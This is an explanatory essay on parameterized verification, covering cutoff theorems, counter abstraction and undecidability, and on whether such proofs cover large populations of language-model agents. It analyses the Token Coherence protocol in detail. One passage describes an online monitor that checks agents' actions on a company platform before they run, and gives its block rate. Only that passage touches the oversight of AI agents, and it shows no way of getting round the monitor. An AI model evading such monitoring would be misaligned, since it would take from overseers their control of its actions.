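# Whether proofs about identical processes apply to populations of learning AI agents

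## Proofs for any number of processes, and populations of AI agents

Parameterized verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems whose number of participants isn't fixed in advance, so each proof covers every possible number. The participants are usually processes, which are programs or parts of programs that run side by side and affect one another through messages or shared data. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, mention voting protocols and auctions as cases where the designer writes one set of rules for any number of participants.

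An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. In 2026, at least one company had tens of thousands of agents running simultaneously. Many agents run on the same underlying model, so they resemble copies of one process. Whether proofs about identical processes apply to them depends on what those proofs assume.

### Why ten participants do not settle a thousand

In this example, n workers share a lock that protects a file, and only the worker that holds the lock may write to the file. Each worker is idle, waiting for the lock or holding it. A separate lock process keeps a tally of the workers that hold the lock or wait for it. If a request arrives while the tally is zero, the lock process grants it immediately. When a worker releases the lock, the lock process subtracts one from the tally and, if the tally is still above zero, passes the lock to a waiting worker. Suppose the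 programmer stored the tally in four bits, so that it counts from 0 to 15 and then starts again at 0.

This lock works correctly with up to 16 workers, so no amount of testing with 3 or 10 will reveal a fault. If all 16 hold the lock or wait for it, the tally wrongly reads zero, but no worker is left to make a request. With 17 workers, the last one's request can arrive while the tally reads zero. The lock process then grants it, and two workers write to the same file. The same thing can happen with 1,000 workers. If the programmer had used sixteen bits, the lock would first fail at 65,537 workers, well beyond what most people would think to test.

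A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach, so it is more thorough than testing, which covers only the states that come up in trial runs. It would certainly find the fault in a system of 17 workers, but an ordinary model checker works on one fixed size at a time. Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that checking every size would take infinitely many runs. The larger runs would also need impractical amounts of memory and time, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

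### The basic terms

A *process template* is the description of one process, from which all the copies in a system are made; here it is the list of a worker's three conditions and the moves between them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio write it down as a finite set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, a protocol that says which actions each state permits, and a function that gives the next state after each action. If T is the template, T(n) is the system of n copies running together. To verify a property φ for every size is to show that

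T(n) ⊨ φ for all n ≥ 1,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The lock process is not a copy of a worker, so it needs a template of its own, with a single copy. German and Sistla, in *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (1992), study this very arrangement, one control process with any number of identical user processes.

The *local state* of a process is everything about it that can affect what it does next. A worker's local state is just whether it is idle, waiting or holding. If workers gave up after three refusals, the local state would also include the number of refusals so far.

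Properties come in two main kinds. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, for example that two workers never hold the lock at once. A finite run can refute it. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting worker eventually gets the lock. No finite run can refute it, because the worker might still get the lock later. The four-bit lock has a liveness problem even with three workers, because it may pick any waiting worker on each release and so can pass over the same one forever.

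A system has *full symmetry* if exchanging any two processes leaves its possible behaviour unchanged. A lock that served low-numbered processes first would break this symmetry, because process 9 could never go ahead of process 4 when both were waiting.

With symmetry in place, it doesn't matter which worker is in which state. *Counter abstraction* therefore records only how many processes are in each local state, such as seven idle, two waiting and one holding. Ten workers with three states each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lists of who is doing what, but only 66 sets of counts. For 1,000 workers, there are about 10⁴⁷⁷ lists and 501,501 sets of counts. Moves also become arithmetic. A release with nobody waiting lowers the holding count by one and raises the idle count by one. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, a survey of the field by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes such a move as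 adding a fixed vector to a list of natural numbers. If n is unbounded, so are the counts, so abstraction does not by itself reduce the problem to a finite one, but it does put the problem into a form that mathematicians know a good deal about.

*Simulation* is a relation between two systems in which one can match every step of the other. If a small system can match everything a big one does, then a safety property of the small system also holds for the big one. Suppose 1,000 workers share a lock without the bug, which records only whether it is free or taken. A system of three workers can match whatever the lock and two of the 1,000 workers do, because the third worker can stand in for whichever of the other 998 has the lock. Steps among the 998 that change nothing for the pair or the lock need no match. By symmetry, the same argument applies to any pair.

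So for this lock, checking three workers settles whether two workers can ever hold it at once, for every n. Three is a *cutoff*, meaning a number c such that checking systems of up to c copies settles the property for every larger system. For the four-bit lock, the cutoff for the same property is 17; three is too few because one stand-in can't reproduce the effect of fifteen workers waiting at the same moment. Testers' hunch that a bug in a big system would already have shown up in a small one becomes a theorem only if a cutoff is proved.

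Cutoffs can also come from a much simpler argument. In *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols Is Easy*, Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) ask whether a whole population of processes that interact in pairs, with no special member such as a lock process, can get from a starting state to a final one. They build on a lemma by Horn and Sangnier that if n processes can do it and n + 1 can too, then so can every population of n² or more, because a large population can split into groups of n and n + 1 that each finish on their own. With groups of three and four, for instance, 9 is 3 + 3 + 3, 10 is 3 + 3 + 4, 11 is 3 + 4 + 4, and so on. "Cutoff" has a slightly different meaning here, the size from which the answer is always yes. Finding out whether such a size exists takes only polynomial time, but the size itself may be exponentially large in the description of the protocol,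 so a cutoff can be proved to exist and still be too large to test.

### No algorithm settles every case

No program can correctly determine, for every template and every property, whether the property holds for all n. Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2023), credits this undecidability result to Apt and Kozen's *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986).

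The usual way to prove results of this type, according to Bloem and colleagues, is to build a computer out of the processes. A two-counter machine, one of the simplest computers, is a short program plus two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Yet no algorithm can determine in general whether such a machine will ever stop. To imitate the machine, one process follows the program while n others store the counter values, for instance by each occupying a state that stands for one unit of the first or second counter. Together they can store values up to n, which is enough to imitate n steps of the machine. The bad event is that the controlling process reaches "stop". If the machine's counters climb past a million before it stops, systems with a few hundred processes will never show the bad event, but a sufficiently large system will. An algorithm that could determine, for all such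 systems, whether they are safe for every n could therefore also determine whether any two-counter machine ever stops, which is impossible.

As with the four-bit lock, the fault first appears at a particular size, but here that size depends on a computation whose outcome nobody can work out in general.

Every positive result therefore involves a compromise. Kouvaros lists two options. A method can be incomplete, meaning that it sometimes returns no verdict, or it can restrict the systems or properties it handles. Restricting a system can mean restricting its processes or how they communicate. Small differences in these restrictions can change what is decidable. According to Bloem and colleagues, safety and liveness are both decidable when any process can interact with any other, two at a time, but if one process can broadcast to all the rest at once, only safety remains decidable. Changing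 a couple of words in the property can matter nearly as much. For processes that interact in pairs, Balasubramanian and colleagues note that it is easy to compute whether *at least one* process can ever be in a given state. Deciding whether *exactly one* can be there requires an amount of computation that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

Cutoffs do not always exist, but Kouvaros sees strong empirical evidence that they do for real-world systems. He says that the exceptions often involve impractical cyclic behaviours, where the number of possible repetitions depends on the exact number of agents. This evidence is encouraging for anyone verifying a hand-written protocol, but it is weaker for agents built on neural networks. In the same paper, Kouvaros leaves unbounded systems of "neuro-symbolic" agents, which perceive through a neural network and act by explicit rules, to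 future work. Language-model agents are even less like a template with a handful of states.

### What an agent consists of

A language model is a large mathematical function from text to text. Its *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the function. The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next, so any continuity the agent has must come from the software around it.

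The *context* is the text the model receives in a given call. It usually starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that set the agent's role, followed by the task and a record of what has happened so far. Its maximum length is the context window. *Memory* is material the agent keeps outside the context, in files or a database, and can bring back later. Several agents may share it. In *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski (2026) reports the advice of Clement Pang, who spent six months building a system for running many agents together. Pang advises giving agents a specification outside the context window, where they can read, search and edit it as they work. *Tools* are operations the agent can call, such as running a command, searching a mailbox or sending a message to another agent.

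The *loop* that joins these parts is ordinary software, often called a harness by engineers. The harness assembles the context, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops the run.

In the terms of the workers and the lock example, an agent's weights and harness are the natural candidates for the template. Its local state is whatever else can affect its next step: its context, its private memory, the condition of its tools and what it has permission to do with them. A worker has three local states. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and a window of 200,000 tokens has 10^1,000,000 possible full contexts, which is a finite number but doesn't include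 the possible contents of its memory.

### Populations of agents in 2026

The largest documented population is at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes public measures of AI development, including how well people oversee agents' actions. According to Soni's Reuters report on the post, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same figure for the "most-used" internal platform, so the company-wide total may well be higher.

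These agents share a platform, and all their actions pass through an online monitor before execution. That month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. The block rate describes what the agents did in one August, whereas a proof would cover everything that they, or twice as many of them, could do. The platform's head count also doesn't establish that all 30,000 agents ran the same version of Claude with the same instructions and permissions.

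Abnormal's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* gives more detail on what agents share and where they differ. Abnormal sells email security, and its agents investigate suspicious messages. The figure in the title is the daily average of completed investigations from 29 September to 28 October 2026, about 54 a minute, and doesn't show how many agents ran at once. The agents share a harness, access to models and a catalogue of tools, so an improvement to a tool reaches every agent that uses it. Each team writes its own system prompt and picks its own tools and context. When a model keeps failing, the harness switches the investigation to a fallback model, so even the weights may change partway through a job.

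The members of populations like these have a lot in common internally, but the proofs require something more definite than that they are "copies". Someone who has shown that T(n) ⊨ φ for every n, and wants to rely on it for 30,000 agents, needs to know which of the proof's assumptions that population meets and whether its engineers can make the others true.

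## What a proof for every population size assumes

One protocol written for language-model agents is small enough to prove correct for every n in a few lines. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, proposes it as a way to save money. Many frameworks that run several agents together send the full text of a shared file to every agent at every step. Five agents that take fifty steps with an 8,192-token plan would consume 2,048,000 tokens this way, most of them repeats. Under Parakhin's scheme, each agent keeps its own copy and fetches a new one only when the old one has gone out of date. The idea comes from multiprocessor hardware, where each core has a private cache and a protocol called MESI keeps track of which cached copies are still good. Each agent is in one of four states with respect to the file:

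- *Modified*: it has changed the file and holds the only valid copy.
- *Exclusive*: it holds the only copy and may write to it.
- *Shared*: it holds a valid copy, as others may, and may only read.
- *Invalid*: its copy is out of date, so it must fetch a new one before use.

Parakhin wrote the protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and ran the model checker TLC on three agents and one file. He reports that TLC explored about 2,400 states and found no violation of three properties: two agents are never both in Modified, the file's version number never goes down, and no agent works from an old copy for more than a set number of steps. He expects the same for ten agents because the specification is symmetric, but writes, "I have not verified it and will not claim it." That caution is right for someone who has only the checker's output, but the first property is no harder to prove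 for ten agents than for three.

### The proof

Let m, e, s and i be the numbers of agents in Modified, Exclusive, Shared and Invalid, so that m + e + s + i = n. All agents start in Shared, so the initial counts are (0, 0, n, 0). Parakhin lists four actions, and each becomes a rule about the counts.

| Action | Possible when | Counts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read | m + e + s ≥ 1 | (m, e, s, i) |
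| Upgrade | s ≥ 1 | (0, 1, 0, n − 1) |
| Write | m + e ≥ 1 | (1, 0, 0, n − 1) |
| Fetch | i ≥ 1 | (m, e, s + 1, i − 1) |

An agent gets permission to write through Upgrade, which moves it from Shared to Exclusive and makes every other agent Invalid. For example, if six agents are at (1, 0, 2, 3) and one of the two sharers upgrades, they move to (0, 1, 0, 5). Write also makes every other agent Invalid, but the writer ends up in Modified.

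The claim is that m + e never exceeds 1. The sum starts at 0. Upgrade and Write both set it to exactly 1, whatever it was before, and Read and Fetch don't change m or e. So no action can raise m + e above 1. The number n appears only as the count of agents left over, so the argument holds for 3 agents, 10 or 30,000. Parakhin's first property follows, because m can't be 2 if m + e is at most 1.

Ignoring the version and step counters makes the saving over exhaustive checking easy to calculate. After the first upgrade, exactly one agent owns the file. There are n choices for the owner, two for its state (Modified or Exclusive), and two for the state of each of the other n − 1 agents (Shared or Invalid). That gives n·2ⁿ states, or 1 + n·2ⁿ with the starting state. TLC could have handled the 25 states for three agents or the 10,241 for ten, but thirty agents have about 32 billion. There are only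 2n + 1 count vectors, or 61 for thirty agents, because after the first upgrade only the owner's state and the number of sharers (0 to n − 1) vary.

### What the proof takes for granted

**The proof assumes that the agents are identical copies**, so each row of the table covers all n agents. Suppose one agent runs an outdated harness that lets it write from Shared without an upgrade and without notifying the other agents. Its write changes the counts to (m + 1, e, s − 1, i). If another agent is in Modified at that moment, there are now two writers, even if only one agent in 30,000 runs the outdated harness. Some theorems cover populations with several templates, but they also require every template to be in the table.

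**Each agent has finitely many local states.** The proof checks cases, and it ends because there are only four states and a handful of moves between them. The table omits agents' contexts, which differ widely, but the proof covers every possible order of permitted moves, so it doesn't matter why an agent chose to upgrade rather than read. The omission would matter if the context could change what a move *does*. If an agent's only record that its copy is Invalid were a line in its context, and the harness cut that line to save space, the agent would keep reading the old copy. The four states therefore have to be stored in the harness or in a central service, where the model can't lose them.

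**No rule depends on who an agent is.** The rules refer to "this agent" and "all the others", never to a specific agent such as agent 7. If a rule let low-numbered agents upgrade first, the counts would not be enough to tell which agent could move next. The single-writer property would still hold, because a priority rule only removes moves, and that can't add a bad run. A rule that gave one agent extra moves could break the property. For example, if agent 1 were a supervisor that could upgrade without invalidating the others, m + e could reach 2.

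**The communication rules are fixed, and here communication is also instantaneous.** An upgrade changes every other agent's state in the same step. In Parakhin's implementation, notices of upgrades travel over an event bus, a message service assumed to deliver each notice at least once, eventually. Suppose agents A and B are both in Shared. A upgrades, and before the notice arrives, B, still listed as Shared in its own record, upgrades too. Each agent's own record then allows it to write, unless the central service refuses B while A's claim is outstanding. The prose description of the protocol includes a lock that would refuse B. The printed Upgrade action has no such check and doesn't need one, because nothing in that model is in transit. Parakhin acknowledges that he has shown the match with hardware only for settled states and has not formalised what happens while messages are in transit.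 The printed actions also omit crashes and the lease timer meant to deal with them.

**The property belongs to a restricted class.** The bound on m + e is a safety property about how many agents are in certain states, which is exactly what counts can express. Liveness is harder to prove. For every n, an Invalid agent eventually gets a fresh copy if we assume *weak fairness*, meaning that an action that stays continuously possible is eventually taken. Only its own fetch can take an agent out of Invalid, so the fetch stays possible until it happens. Parakhin notes this but did not have TLC check it. The corresponding claim for writing is false, even with two agents. B fetches a copy, A writes before B can upgrade, B becomes Invalid again, and this can repeat forever. B's upgrade is possible only intermittently, so weak fairness does not guarantee it.

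Kouvaros and Lomuscio also exclude any formula with a "next step" operator, because its truth can depend on the exact number of agents. If everyone has to fetch once and only one agent moves at a time, "everyone can be finished ten steps from now" is true for ten agents and false for eleven. Checking small systems could not settle such a property for every population size.

### Two places where the printed actions differ from the description

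The proof is about the four actions as printed, which differ from the intended protocol in two places.

The first concerns Modified, which Parakhin defines as the state in which an agent has the only valid copy and all others are invalidated. Fetch, as printed, leaves the owner's state unchanged. Suppose there are two agents, and A upgrades, A writes, and then B fetches. The counts go from (0, 0, 2, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1), then (1, 0, 0, 1), then (1, 0, 1, 0), which puts one agent in Modified while the other is in Shared. The single-writer theorem is still true because it doesn't cover readers, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody reads while somebody is halfway through a change.

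By the definition, the central copy is out of date until the writer commits its changes, yet the printed Fetch gives B the latest version number. B could therefore have the text of version 1 labelled as version 2. TLC can't detect this because the model has version numbers but no text. The prose describes a Commit operation that returns the writer to Shared, but the printed actions don't include it.

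Hardware avoids the problem by making the owner pass on its changes and switch to Shared when another core requests a read. The corresponding Fetch would lead to (0, 0, m + e + s + 1, i − 1). Then a stronger property holds for every n, namely that s = 0 whenever m + e = 1, because Upgrade and Write leave no sharers, the new Fetch leaves no owner, and Read changes nothing. The repair changes one row and adds one line to the proof.

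The second discrepancy is in the staleness rule. Each agent has a step counter, which every read raises by one, and a record of the file version at its last synchronisation. The step counter minus that version number must be at most 3. The counter starts at 0 and the version at 1, so after five reads by one agent the difference is 5 − 1 = 4, which breaks the rule. None of the printed actions resets the counter, not even Fetch. TLC should find this violation in five steps, so its clean result presumably came from a specification with some limit or reset that the printed one lacks. The figure of 2,400 states also suggests this, because the step counters and the version number in the printed specification can rise without limit.

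The rule also doesn't measure whether an agent's copy is current. The version number changes only when an agent writes, and a write makes every other agent Invalid, so any agent that isn't Invalid has the current version number on record. The agent that broke the rule with its fifth read had a current copy. Conversely, an agent that has just fetched version 100 could keep reading until its counter reached 103.

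The proof about m + e still holds, because no action in the table depends on a counter. But an unbounded counter gives each agent infinitely many local states, so a theorem that requires a finite template does not cover it. A repaired rule would set the counter to 0 at every fetch, block reads once the counter reached 3, and let a blocked agent fetch again. The counter would then have four possible values, and each agent would have at most 16 local states.

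Parakhin's test of what happens without invalidation has a similar flaw. He changed Upgrade so that it no longer invalidates the other agents, and he reports that TLC then found two agents in Modified, after both had upgraded and both had written. That can't happen with the printed Write, because the first agent's write makes the second Invalid, and an Invalid agent can't write. The change instead allows two agents to be in Exclusive at once, so m + e reaches 2, although m never exceeds 1. The reported failure requires a Write that changes only the writer's own state, as the prose describes it.

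### Cutoff theorems and their conditions

Few protocols allow a proof this short. For others, checking a few small systems can replace the search for a proof, as long as a cutoff theorem covers that class of protocol.

The smallest cutoffs come from Kouvaros and Lomuscio. For the class of systems they study, the cutoff is the number of agents the property mentions, which is one for "no robot leaves its goal region" and two for a statement about any pair. In one test, their tool settled a two-robot property for every population size in under 0.1 seconds, while an ordinary check of 90 robots was still building its model after an hour. The agents must be copies of one finite template, and each action must involve either one agent alone or all of them doing the same thing. In the proof, every extra agent copies whatever agent 1 does.

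Token Coherence falls outside this class, although its agents are identical and its property is about pairs, because an upgrade singles out one agent and treats the rest differently. If an extra agent copied the owner of the file, the file would have two owners, which must be ruled out.

Emerson and Namjoshi's *Reasoning About Rings* (1995) covers identical finite-state processes in a circle that pass a single token in one direction. The cutoff is 2 for a property of each process on its own, 3 for a process and its neighbour, 4 for any two processes, and 5 for a process, its neighbour and any third. The cutoffs are this small because the rest of the ring only delays the token's return, and a property written without a "next" operator cannot depend on how long the delay lasts. For a single process, one other process is enough to produce the delay. Two processes that may sit anywhere need another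 process in each of the two gaps between them, which makes the cutoff 4.

The token must carry no information. If it can have even two values, the problem becomes undecidable, as Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) note in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*, citing earlier work by Suzuki. The fixed direction matters too. In *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) prove undecidability for processes that may choose where to send the token or where to receive it from. A ring of language-model agents that hand one another written notes clearly fails the first condition, unless whoever applies the theorem can show that the notes' contents don't affect the property.

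Emerson and Kahlon's *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (2000) covers guards, which are conditions on what the other processes are doing. One kind of guard requires at least one other process to be in state X. For example, an agent may merge its work only while some other agent is reviewing. With guards of this kind, if the template has b local states, the cutoff for a property of one process is b + 2. The small system contains the process of interest, one process that stays in each state the large system ever occupies, and one more that can keep moving if the run must be infinite. A template with four states therefore requires checking six processes. For a language-model agent whose local state includes a full context window, b alone is about 10^1,000,000. The theorem still holds, but nobody can use it until the agent has been reduced to a few states.

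Jaber and colleagues cover a broader class, which includes the printed Token Coherence actions. Each action has a fixed number of senders, and every other process reacts based only on its own state. In an upgrade, one sender moves from Shared to Exclusive, and every other process becomes Invalid. For such systems without guards, they prove that an algorithm can decide, for all n at once, whether k processes can ever be in a given state together.

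The algorithm works backwards from the bad set, here all count vectors with m ≥ 2. It adds every vector from which a single action leads into the set, repeats this until it finds no new vectors, and then checks whether the set contains a starting state. For Token Coherence, the search stops at once. Write ends with m = 1 and Upgrade with m = 0, so only Read and Fetch can end in the bad set, and only if they began there. In general, the search always stops because additional processes never disable an action. Each set it builds therefore consists of finitely many smallest vectors and everything above them, and such a set can't keep growing forever.

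A guard can make a step that is possible in a small population impossible in a larger one. Suppose Parakhin had repaired Fetch by allowing it only while every agent is in Shared or Invalid. Adding one agent in Modified would then disable a fetch that was possible without it. Jaber and colleagues note that freely combining broadcasts with guards of this "every process" kind makes even safety undecidable. They restore decidability with a condition they call well-behavedness. Roughly, if an action moves its senders into the set of states that some guard requires, all the other processes must also move into that set or be able to get there without help.

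Their example is a group of smoke detectors that must agree on at most two detectors to call the fire department. If two of five detectors have noticed smoke, a broadcast turns those two into candidates and makes the other three idle. The group then chooses up to two candidates to report, but only once every detector is either a candidate or idle. The property to prove is that three detectors never report at once, and its cutoff is 3.

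The cutoff here equals the number of processes in the property because the template meets a further condition. Broadly, a process can reach the reporting state without needing particular other processes to be in particular states. A program can check this on the template alone in polynomial time. Jaber and colleagues applied their conditions to seven designs, including a lock service, a key-value store and a NASA landing protocol for small airports, and got cutoffs between 2 and 5. Every check at the cutoff took less than 20 seconds. With more than nine processes, the checks for all seven designs exceeded the 30-minute limit.

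### Whether a cutoff always exists

Researchers use the word "cutoff" in different senses, so the following two claims are both right even though they seem to conflict. Jaber and colleagues state that a cutoff exists for any given system and any safety property. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, say that many systems have none, even for basic properties.

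The first claim is almost trivial for any one system and safety property. If some size violates the property, the smallest such size is a cutoff, and if no size does, 1 is a cutoff. This proves that a cutoff exists but not how to find it. If an algorithm could find one for every system in a class, we could decide the property by checking all sizes up to the cutoff, and for some classes the property is known to be undecidable. By the same reasoning, Aminof and colleagues infer that there are no cutoffs where their problem is undecidable, meaning that no single number works for the whole class.

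Horn and Sangnier, like Balasubramanian and colleagues, define a "cutoff" as a population size at and above which all agents can finish together. If agents review each other's work in pairs and both members of a pair finish at the same moment, they can all finish if their number is even, but an odd number always leaves one over. This protocol therefore has no cutoff. For protocols in which either partner can start an interaction, Horn and Sangnier prove that a cutoff exists if all agents can finish together in at least one even-sized population and at least one odd-sized population.

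Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, use yet another definition of a cutoff, as a size c whose verdict, yes or no, is also the verdict at every larger size. They too warn that a cutoff need not exist. Even when one does, results for smaller sizes can be misleading. They studied robots on a five-by-five grid that turn back when they lose touch with their neighbours, and asked whether every robot is back in contact again and again. That fails for one robot, holds for two, and fails for three or more. The cutoff is 3, and a test with two robots would have given the wrong answer for every larger swarm.

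Anyone who reads that a protocol "has a cutoff" therefore needs to know which of these definitions the theorem uses and how large the cutoff is. Jaber and colleagues construct an eight-state core in which the relevant processes go round two loops, one with three states and one with five. The target becomes reachable only when both loops are at the right point at once, which first happens after 14 steps. Each step uses up one process for good, as do the first and last moves, so the smallest system that reaches the target has 16 processes, and a check of 15 would find nothing. If the loop lengths p and q have no common factor, the smallest such system has pq + 1 processes, so loops of 101 and 103 states would need 10,404.

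That growth is only quadratic, and cutoffs can grow much faster. For systems with broadcasts, Jaber and colleagues conclude from an earlier complexity result that cutoffs can grow faster than any primitive recursive function of the template's size. Such functions include exponentials, towers of exponentials and anything else that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Token Coherence uses broadcasts, so belonging to this class would not by itself have justified stopping at three agents. The short proof about m + e does justify it, and so would a theorem that gives a small cutoff, once someone has checked that the template meets the theorem's conditions.

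## Checking whether the agents are copies of one process

Agents in a working population always differ in some way. Besides its weights and harness, an agent may have its own role, tools, conversation history and stored documents (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*). Some of these differences don't prevent a proof from applying. Two agents can be in different local states and still be copies of one template, just as an idle worker and a waiting worker are. They are not copies if the same local state allows them different moves, or if the same move has different effects.

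### Context and memory

Agents that differ only in context pass this test, because the context is part of an agent's local state. Suppose two agents have the same weights, harness and tools, but one's system prompt makes it a researcher and the other's makes it an editor. Many theorems require all copies to begin in the same state. The template can meet this condition with a starting state called "not yet briefed" and a move from there to every possible first context. The researcher and the editor are then copies that took different first moves.

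Treating the agents as copies of one template requires a template with a state for each of the 10^1,000,000 possible full contexts, so cutoffs that grow with the number of states are useless. Counter abstraction doesn't help either, since it would need one counter for every possible context. In a population of 30,000, nearly all the counters would be 0 and most of the rest would be 1. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's cutoffs don't depend on the template's size, but using them would still require checking a system of one or two agents with 10^1,000,000 states each.

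Memory outside the context can make the check harder. If an agent can add to its notes without limit, it has infinitely many local states, like an agent with an unbounded step counter. An agent with two such note files can use their lengths as the counters of a two-counter machine, because it can add a line, delete a line or check whether a file is empty. So no algorithm can decide in general whether even one such agent will ever take a given action. A storage quota makes the number of states finite again, though a one-megabyte file still has 2^8,000,000 possible contents.

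Memory that several agents share needs its own template with a single copy, like the lock process, because it is not part of any one agent's local state.

The practical solution is to use a template that contains only what the protocol depends on, such as the four states of Token Coherence. This works only if the context never changes what a move does.

### Tools, permissions and several templates

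Agents with different tools or permissions are not copies of one process. An agent that is allowed to deploy code has an action that other agents lack, however similar their contexts, so the population needs two templates. At Abnormal, each team picks its own tools, so there is at least one template for each distinct set of tools.

Some cutoff theorems allow processes built from several different templates. *Parameterized Model-Checking of Timed Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (Spalazzi and Spegni, 2014) extends a theorem of Emerson and Kahlon's to processes with clocks. In these systems, a process may take certain steps only while all the others are in listed states, and the list must always include the starting states. Each template Uᵢ has its own cutoff cᵢ. A property holds for all numbers of copies exactly when it holds for every combination with between 0 and cᵢ copies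 of each Uᵢ.

Suppose a team consists of planners, coders and reviewers, with cutoffs of 2, 2 and 3. If each role always has at least one member, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 team compositions to check. If roles may be empty, there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. For a safety property about a few individual processes, only the largest team needs checking, with two planners, two coders and three reviewers. A process that stays in its starting state never blocks another, so any bad run of a smaller team can also occur in the largest team while the extra members stay idle.

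The work grows quickly with the number of roles. Twenty roles with a cutoff of 2 each give about a million combinations to check, even if every role always has at least one process, and the largest combination has 40 processes. The list of templates must also be complete before the proof begins. If every agent gets its own set of permissions, the number of templates grows with n, so there is no fixed list U₁, …, Uₘ and the theorem doesn't apply. Fifty teams that run thousands of agents from fifty fixed configurations do have a fixed list.

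One template can sometimes cover all the roles, with each copy's first move permanently setting its role. The property must then hold for every mix of roles. This doesn't work for a role that must have exactly one member, such as a coordinator, because two copies could both pick it.

### Agents that consult data

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, verify systems without using cutoffs. Their method allows any fixed list of agent templates, any number of agents per template, and one environment. An agent's rules may refer to other agents' variables and to background tables that don't change during a run. If the method finds a system safe, the system is safe whatever those tables contain. In an agent population, such a table might record which teams may read which folders.

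Like Jaber and colleagues' algorithm, the method works backwards from the bad states, but it describes sets of states with logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to compare them. The search always ends if the rules and the property satisfy a condition on their form that Felli and colleagues call locality.

This is only a limited relaxation, because each agent still has finitely many local states. Felli and colleagues leave agents that read and write a database to future work. They report that earlier research extended cutoffs to templates with infinitely many states for one class of systems, but the procedure sometimes ends inconclusively.

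Their main example also shows that the templates alone don't determine the answer. Robots try to reach a target through waypoint A or waypoint B. A cannon blocks A with a pulse and fires at B whenever robots arrive there. If a shot destroys every robot at B, no number of robots can get through. If it is certain to destroy only one, two robots that move together may be enough. The robots' template is the same in both cases, and only the rule about who must take part in a shared action differs.

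### One leader and many contributors

Contributors in a crowd don't always have to be finite-state. Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar (2013), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems*, study one leader and any number of contributors that communicate through a shared register, which holds one value from a fixed set. A process can read or write the register in a single step, but it can't do both without the possibility of interruption in between. The contributors are identical and anonymous, while the leader may run a different program.

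These restrictions make a large group easier to analyse. Suppose one contributor writes the value "done". A second contributor could have copied it all along, reading and writing each value right after the first one did. No other process could detect this, because the register would hold the same values as before. If the second contributor stops just before writing "done", it can write that value at any later moment. With enough contributors, a value therefore stays available once it has become available. We only need to track the order in which new values become available, and a register with ten values allows at most ten such events.

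Esparza and colleagues prove that checking safety is coNP-complete for finite-state processes, so every violation has a short certificate that is quick to check, though finding one may take exponential time. For pushdown processes, which have an unlimited stack like programs with recursive calls, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm needs a moderate amount of memory but possibly a great deal of time. The problem is also coNP-complete for Turing machines if both their private computation and the number of times they use the register are bounded. If a leader could compute without limit before writing "stop", checking whether it ever does so would require solving the halting problem.

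*Model Checking Parameterized Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems* (2015) points out that liveness is undecidable for a fixed number of pushdown processes, but decidable when there may be arbitrarily many contributors. The paper explains that contributors may reply to an old message from the leader long after the leader has moved on, so a complicated exchange can't rely on precise timing. *On parametrized verification of asynchronous, shared-memory pushdown systems* (2016) shows that the liveness problem with arbitrarily many contributors is PSPACE-complete, and also handles some properties that mention both the leader and the contributors.

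*General Decidability Results for Asynchronous Shared-Memory Programs* (2021) covers a different model, in which a program queues tasks to run later. For a broad family of task types, safety is decidable exactly when an algorithm can determine whether a task has any possible run. These tasks don't have to be finite-state either.

A coordinator with many interchangeable workers and a shared status field comes close to the leader-and-contributors model. This setup no longer fits the model if workers sign their messages, because they are then not anonymous. Free text in the field is also a problem, since even ten-token messages allow 10^50 values. An operation such as "claim this task if nobody has" falls outside the model too, because it combines a read with a write. The shadow argument shows that without such an operation, two workers can both believe they have claimed the same task.

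### Names and broken symmetry

Agents can have different names and still be symmetric. Felli and colleagues give every agent a unique name, but the agents' rules can only check whether two names are the same. Fischer's protocol, which Spalazzi and Spegni verify for any number of processes, also meets this restriction. A process writes its name in a shared variable, waits for a set time, and goes ahead only if its name is still there. If two processes swapped names everywhere, nothing else would change.

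A rule such as "if in doubt, defer to agent 1" breaks the symmetry between agents. Taking locks in alphabetical order keeps the agents interchangeable if they all use the same pool of locks, but singles out an agent if each one shares a lock with each neighbour.

The dining philosophers problem, a classic problem about shared resources, shows why designers may want that. In it, n philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose they all start in the same state, follow the same deterministic program, and take turns round the table, with each turn involving at most one fork. In the first round, they all do the same thing to the fork on the same side, say the left. Those are n different forks, so no philosopher's turn affects what another one finds. They are therefore all in the same state again after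 the round, and the same argument applies to every later round. If one philosopher had two forks at the end of a round, they all would, which would take 2n forks. There are only n, so nobody ever eats with this order of turns.

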